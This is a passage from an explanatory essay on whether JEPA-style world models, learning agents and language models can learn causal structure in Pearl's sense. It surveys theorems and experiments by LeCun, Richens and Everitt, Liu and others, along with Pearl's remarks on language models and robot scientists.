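A single answer requires Pearl's extra step of inferring the unobserved factors from what actually happened. Part of LeCun's 2022 design looks suited to this step. A predictor of the form Pred(s, a, z) resembles Pearl's equation Y ← f(X, U), with z in the place of U, and the system already searches for the z that best explains an observed outcome. It could keep that z, change the action and predict again. The 2022 paper does not propose this, and ordinary training would not make the answer reliable, because a predictor can match every crash rate in the table under either account of who crashes. *Counterfactual World Models* calls the missing link between a case's outcomes under different actions "the fundamental obstacle to individual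 counterfactual world modeling". Pearl's models overcome this obstacle only because someone has assumed the right equations.

### What LeCun and his colleagues proved

LeCun's main theoretical result on world models also concerns mixed-up coordinates. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) worked out when training recovers the world's real variables. LeJEPA is a form of JEPA that prevents collapse by making the representations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with equal spread in every direction.

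They imagine a world with N hidden variables v, such as positions and speeds, which an unknown process turns into images. The network sees pairs of images from nearby moments. If h(v) is its representation of the first and h(v′) of the second, training minimises

E‖h(v′) − h(v)‖², subject to h(v) following the standard Gaussian distribution

The main theorem assumes that the hidden variables are Gaussian and independent, and that they change according to v′ = ρv + √(1−ρ²)η, where η is fresh noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. The objective then reaches its minimum exactly when h(v) = Qv, where Q is a rotation or reflection. So the network recovers the true variables, except that it may have rotated or reflected the axes.

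The proof splits each output of the network into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which account for shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. The correlation between the two moments is then

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one only 0.81. Any distortion of the true variables lowers the correlation, so the best representation does not distort them.

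Klindt and colleagues also proved that no other distribution gives this guarantee within the broader class of worlds whose variables are independent and stationary and change with additive noise. A third theorem shows that small failures to meet the training objective cause only small errors. A fourth shows that planning with the learned variables gives the same plan, with the same score, as planning with the true ones, provided that rotating the variables doesn't change how plans are scored. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, taking some standard lemmas as given.

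These theorems are about recovering the state of the world, and they leave most of Pearl's question open. They assume that each hidden variable evolves independently, so a causal diagram of that world would only have arrows from each variable to its own next value. The first theorem involves no actions, and the planning theorem takes their effects as given. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the part of the model that predicts the effects of actions "must still be learned", and suggest that later work treat actions as interventions. A rotation can also mix position with speed, and then changing one learned coordinate changes several real quantities at once.

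Their experiment with a simulated two-jointed robot arm shows how much the source of the data matters. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear formula could recover the angles from the representation with an R² of up to 0.95. When the images came from an agent pursuing goals, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5. The agent's movements broke the theorem's assumptions, though they introduced no confounding. They recommend collecting data by exploration that resembles a random walk. This is close to what the braking example suggests, which is to be wary of data from an agent that had its own reasons for acting.

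### Does JEPA contain any causal structure?

A critic can object that JEPA is only a predictor with an extra input. It has no causal diagram, and its objective rewards a useful correlation as much as a real cause. Kori and Russo write that LeJEPA does not by itself specify the causal variables, the mechanisms or the targets of intervention. The survey *World Models* (2026) argues that representations trained only to reduce prediction error often lack the modular structure that valid interventions require.

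LeCun co-authored *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which attempts to add causal structure to a world model. It represents a scene as separate objects, hides some of them from the network and trains it to predict the hidden ones from the rest. This improved performance on questions about videos, especially counterfactual questions. The researchers did not test whether the relations it learned match a known causal graph. Hiding a ball from the network also differs from removing it from the table, because the hidden ball still affects how the others move in the video. *Do-JEPA* (2026) builds on the premise that interventions can identify hidden causal variables where observations cannot, but it doesn't recover such variables or their graph from pixels either.

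The best reply to the objection is that a model can be right about interventions without containing a diagram. A randomised trial measures a drug's effect without one, and the planner that braked at random measured the effect of braking in the same way. Actions can also help a JEPA separate the variables. Liu and colleagues considered a world with d state variables, each produced from some of the variables' previous values, the latest action and its own noise. They assumed that an image fully determines the state, and that at least 2d + 1 actions change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. They proved that the best solution to their version of the JEPA objective then recovers every variable separately, without the mixing that a rotation leaves behind, although it may reorder the variables and stretch their scales.

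Their simulations support the theorem. The average correlation between learned and true variables rose from 0.86 with five distinct action settings to 0.96 with fifty. Working out which variables affect which was harder, and the F1 score for recovering these arrows reached only about 0.70 (1 is perfect). In a test on recordings of real robots, they trained their model on three kinds of robot and then predicted the movements of two others. The R² of these predictions was still above 0.90 after 20 steps, while two earlier JEPA models did much worse.

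The reply refutes the claim that a JEPA cannot learn anything causal, but it is weaker as a defence of LeCun's whole programme. Liu and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of the action. That is false of the driving logs, where the unseen cyclist is the reason for braking. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by observation because trials in the real world are "expensive and dangerous". The more a system relies on recordings of other people's actions, the more it needs either a state that includes the reasons for those actions or the kind of causal assumptions Pearl works with.

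Kori and Russo sketch a way to combine the two approaches. In their example, a robot looks at a table with a red block and a blue block. A network first turns the pixels into objects with properties such as position and speed, along with relations such as one block leaning on another. Causal discovery then looks for arrows between those variables, and a planner uses the result to choose actions. Each stage needs its own assumptions, and a guarantee for one stage carries over to the plan only if the stages fit together. If two stages label the blocks differently, for instance, a push meant for the red block could move the blue one. Even with the right variables, observation alone generally narrows the causal diagram only to a group of candidates that imply the same statistical independences, so the robot may still have to push a block to find out which is correct. Kori and Russo provide definitions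 and conditions, and leave the algorithms and experiments to later work.

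## Have learning agents and language models changed the argument?

A robot that pushes a block to see what moves is learning about causes in order to do a task. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems that make this link between tasks and causal learning exact. The theorems show what an agent must have learned, given how well it performs, whatever its architecture. The later ones build on a result that Richens and Everitt (2024), of Google DeepMind, proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

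### What an adaptable agent must know

In their setting, an agent observes part of a situation, makes one decision and receives a score. The score depends on the decision and on variables that affect one another according to a causal diagram. The decision affects only the score, as when a doctor judges how ill a patient is. Then someone intervenes on the variables, for example by fixing one at a constant value or by choosing at random between several such changes. The agent is told what the change was but cannot retrain.

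The agent's regret is the gap between the best achievable average score and its own:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

Richens and Everitt proved that if regret stays small after every such change, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the score. With zero regret, the model is exact. As regret rises from zero, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion, and the model may lack weak causal links. The theorem assumes that some changes alter the best decision, and it holds for all tasks except a set of measure zero.

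The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. The following example is adapted from one in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). Suppose an agent bets on whether a bus will be late. The bus is on time 70% of the time without roadworks, and only 10% with them. An observer who knows neither number tells the agent that there are no roadworks, but that with probability 1 − q someone will hold the bus until it is late. The bus is now on time with probability 0.7q. A perfect agent switches its bet to "late" when this falls below 0.5, which happens when q falls below 5/7. The observer can then divide 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7, the probability that the bus is on time without roadworks.

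With roadworks the agent starts by betting on "late", so the observer mixes in a chance that the bus is certain to be on time. The agent switches its bet at q = 5/9, which implies a 90% chance of lateness, compared with 30% before, so roadworks affect lateness. Setting passengers' complaints, which late buses cause, would not have moved the switching point. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that the same method then works backwards to the causes of the roadworks, and so on up the diagram.

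None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem, under which passive observations don't determine the effects of interventions. Richens and Everitt assume an agent that already makes good decisions after interventions, so its decisions contain second-rung information. Their theorem doesn't explain how the agent got that information. An agent that has only watched barometers and storms can't know whether to cancel a picnic after someone pushes the needle down, and more training on the same data won't help. Richens and Everitt write that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one.

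The result supports Pearl's view that robust intelligence needs causal knowledge, but not his preference for explicit diagrams. An observer could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's behaviour, but the agent may have nothing resembling a diagram inside it and may be unable to explain its decisions. The premise is also very demanding, since the agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't see. An agent that copes with fewer changes probably reveals a less complete model.

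### Agents whose actions change the world

Most agents, unlike someone placing a bet, affect the environment they act in. A self-driving car that changes lanes, for example, affects the traffic it then has to drive through. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that the result extends to such cases. The algorithm in their shorter paper requires an agent that always decides optimally, and it does not recover how a decision changes the variables it directly affects. LeCun's world models are meant to predict those changes.

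Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, address that part directly. Their agent lives in an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible and all reachable from one another. It can pursue goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. (Here δ is a proportion, not a difference in scores.) They give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. Its choice reveals which it has the better chance of doing. By posing many such choices, an algorithm can estimate P, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

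√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51-step goals, and about 0.05 for 201 steps. But an agent whose goals concern only the next state can act perfectly without its behavior revealing anything about these probabilities.

The researchers tested the method in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on the results of random actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only partly and shows that goals combining just two different subgoals are enough.

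These theorems support LeCun's case. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become good at long tasks without learning a world model, and they cite his 2022 design among those that build one explicitly. But the theorems also show how much causal information such a model can leave out. If two variables change at the same moment, the transition probabilities almost never determine which affects the other. An agent can reach every goal in a familiar environment without this knowledge, but needs it if someone alters the environment. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. A car's world model could be good enough for every trip on today's roads without determining what would happen if engineers rewired the traffic lights.

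*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) bears on whether a learner needs a diagram to get that extra knowledge. It pools 1,240 trained models and finds that those with better causal graphs also predicted better. But this correlation was confounded, because more variation in the demonstrators' actions improved both the graphs and the predictions. At any fixed amount of variation, the association disappeared, and a model with no graph did as well as one with a graph. The graph did help when the model observed only part of the environment or was given a new layout, while a corrupted graph was worse than none. This is good evidence for putting effort into varied actions first, and it leaves Pearl's diagrams a smaller role in cases where data are limited.

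### Does prediction pick out the wrong variables?

These results concern agents that already perform well. Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, argues that training a network to predict may not produce one. Liu divides the world into a "system" s that the modeller cares about and an "environment" e, which is everything else. An encoder compresses both into a single number, y = w₁s + w₂e, where the weights satisfy w₁² + w₂² = 1. Training minimises the error in predicting the next value, y′, from y:

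R = Var(y) − Cov(y, y′)² / Var(y)

According to the theorem, in some stable worlds every encoder that minimises R gives more weight to the environment than to the system, and a larger network would not correct this. If the environment is slower or less noisy, it is easier to predict, and the objective does not depend on which part the modeller wanted.

Liu's worked example is weaker than the theorem. The system s follows s′ = 0.05s − 0.90e plus noise, and the environment e follows e′ = 0.98e plus noise. The error is 0.174 for an encoder that tracks only the system, 0.100 for one that tracks only the environment and 0.074 for the best mixture. But that mixture puts a weight of about 0.72 on the system and 0.69 on the environment, and the theorem needs the environment to have more weight. Its error is lowest because s and e nearly cancel, which leaves a number that hardly varies. A simpler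 case does prove the claim. If s and e follow identical, separate rules and e is less noisy, the best encoder ignores s.

JEPA's safeguards against collapse would not remove the problem. In the same example, if the output must have a fixed variance, the best encoder puts almost twice as much weight on the environment as on the system.

In the main experiment, Liu trained 2,695 small networks on worlds of this kind and measured what share of each encoder's sensitivity was to the system. The average was 0.49, and only 2.5% of the configurations exceeded 0.70. With 100 environment variables, the best linear encoder was almost entirely insensitive to the system and had 92% lower prediction error than one that tracked it. The best linear encoder was already insensitive to the system with 10 environment variables, so this result doesn't show that the problem worsens as their number grows.

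Another experiment simulated a nonlinear oscillator driven by a slowly changing environment. Networks trained to predict everything represented mainly the environment in 55% of tasks, compared with 24% for networks trained to predict only the oscillator. When the environment's behaviour changed, typical error rose by 82% in the first group but did not rise in the second.

Liu calls the measure "causal fidelity", but it is an odd measure of causal understanding. In the worked example, the environment drives the system, so an encoder that tracks e is tracking a cause. The linear encoder can also keep only one number, whereas a JEPA can keep many, and the set-up includes no actions. Liu's evidence is still relevant to the cyclist whom a driving model's encoder might drop. Training a network only to predict does not ensure that it keeps the information needed for a decision, and the oscillator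 experiment suggests that specifying what it should predict helps.

### What Pearl conceded about language models

Language models also learn by prediction, but they predict text. In the 2023 interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl's co-author Mackenzie asked him whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his view that AI was on the first rung of the ladder. Pearl said they had. "I have had to reconsider my proof," he said, because he had not considered that the training text might contain causal information. In his view, the ladder's restrictions no longer held once "the data is text".

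A hospital's records might show only who took a drug and who recovered, while a medical journal might report that the drug halved the number of deaths in a randomised trial. A language model learns to predict the words of both in the same way. It is still fitting a curve, because it estimates the probability of the next word given the previous ones, but the text it learns from includes the results of interventions and other people's conclusions about causes.

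Pearl later put this more carefully in a podcast interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*. He said that language models don't violate the ladder, because their input already includes information from the higher rungs. They work from "world models authored by you and me". This wording is better because the causal hierarchy theorem is about learners that see only passive observations of the variables in question, and someone who has read the trial report has seen more than that.

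Some writers still hold the stricter view. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that virtually all current language models are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and that any apparent causal reasoning must come from regularities in their training data. The claim about training data may be true, but it undermines the claim that the models are provably restricted. If the regularities include correct reports of experiments, a model can use them to answer second-rung questions correctly, and the theorem does not rule this out.

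Pearl qualified his concession, telling Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own to fit new knowledge into. He had given it the firing squad problem, in which a prisoner would still die if one of two riflemen held his fire. ChatGPT first remarked that shooting people is dangerous, then came closer, and after more prompting gave what Pearl called an A+ answer. But he said a user would have to prompt it again from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

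Pearl also placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program learns from its own moves but can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or work out the effect of doing both A and B from trying each alone. That is a fair criticism of a program that only remembers which moves led to wins, but a world model of LeCun's kind can predict the state after A and then use that state to predict the result of B. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that any agent good enough at long tasks has learned the probabilities needed to do the same.

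In 2026 Pearl still doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, a subject he discussed with Harris (2026) in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, a blog summary of another podcast, reports that Pearl called language models' output a "salad of rumors". He told The Peterman Post that the real test is to give a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and see what it can find out without any articles to read. He did not think a language model could pass, but he saw no obstacle to reaching human-level AI by combining such models with the mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals.

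### Why LeCun doubts them

LeCun objects that text contains too little information. In July 2026, he argued that young children learn more by looking around them than the largest language model can learn from everything written on the internet (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He granted that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well. In his April lecture at Brown, he said that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they are skilled with language (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

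LeCun and Pearl both compare language models unfavourably with small children, but for different reasons. LeCun argues that a child has taken in far more information about how objects look and move, and that the knowledge that matters most was never written down. Pearl thinks text is full of causal knowledge, but objects that people, not the models, did the reasoning that produced it. He describes a baby that needs to control the toys in its crib and bangs them about until it knows which ones make a noise.

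The two objections therefore call for different remedies. Training on millions of hours of video would address much of LeCun's objection, but Pearl would regard the video as more passive data. Giving a language model hospital records and a program that carries out Pearl's calculations would partly address Pearl's objection, but it would not help the model with physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

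### Recall or reasoning?

A correct answer about the firing squad is weak evidence of reasoning, because the puzzle appears in *The Book of Why* and in discussions of it. Pearl once said that faking intelligence amounts to having it. He later explained to The Peterman Post that he meant there are too many causal questions for anyone to store all the answers. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each left alone, set to yes or set to no, there are 3²⁰ possible interventions, or about 3.5 billion. But he thought language models had avoided this problem by using answers that people had already worked out.

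That explanation works for familiar questions but less well for problems with newly invented names and numbers. A tester could turn the riflemen into two valves, either of which fills a tank, and compare a model's answers on the two versions. A model that relies on recall should do worse with the valves, while one that works from the structure should do about as well on both. Pearl's remark about inoculations was a prediction about a test like this, and he made it about systems that are now more than three years old.

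High benchmark scores alone would not settle whether AI models reason causally. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that large models had reached state-of-the-art accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers were still debating whether this was genuine causal reasoning. They describe a more revealing experiment from 2022, in which researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves. The model built an internal representation of the board. When the researchers changed a piece in that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. This worked even for positions unlike those in the training games, which recall of those games cannot easily explain.

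The Othello network shows that training on next-item prediction can produce something that behaves like a causal model, but it does not show that a large language model has one for medicine or economics. Othello has simple, fixed rules, and a complete list of moves determines the board, whereas medical articles leave out most of what happened to the patients.

### The robot scientist

In his 2018 Quanta interview, Pearl said the next step should be something like a robot scientist that plans experiments and answers open questions. In 2023, he told Mackenzie that a machine could not yet modify a theory and try out the new version, though he could imagine how one might.

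A language model that can run programs could do some of that work in AI research. Suppose a company asks one to speed up a new training program. The model can't look up how an untried change to a new program will turn out, so it has to experiment.

An agent that runs experiments has moved beyond association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. When it changes one line of a training program and runs it again, it has set X to x and observed Y, and no hidden common cause determined the change. The Peterman Post's interviewer asked Pearl whether robots that ran experiments and fed the results back to a language model could supply some of what was missing. He answered "Sure", though he still wanted to know how people do it.

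Causes are also unusually easy to learn about in AI research. A programmer who has saved the random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance events, can repeat a run with one thing changed and everything else the same, including unobserved factors. The new run directly shows the counterfactual, what would have happened with that change. A doctor, by contrast, can't go back and withhold a pill from the same patient. An agent that does well in AI research may still be unable to work out from hospital records whether a drug helps.

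Good results would also not show how much the language model contributed compared with its tools, its experiments and any people supervising it. Pearl's test would take away one source of help, the articles. That would be a good way to find out whether a language model can discover causes by itself, but it is a harsh definition of a scientist. Pearl told Mackenzie that people, too, learn a lot about causes from books.
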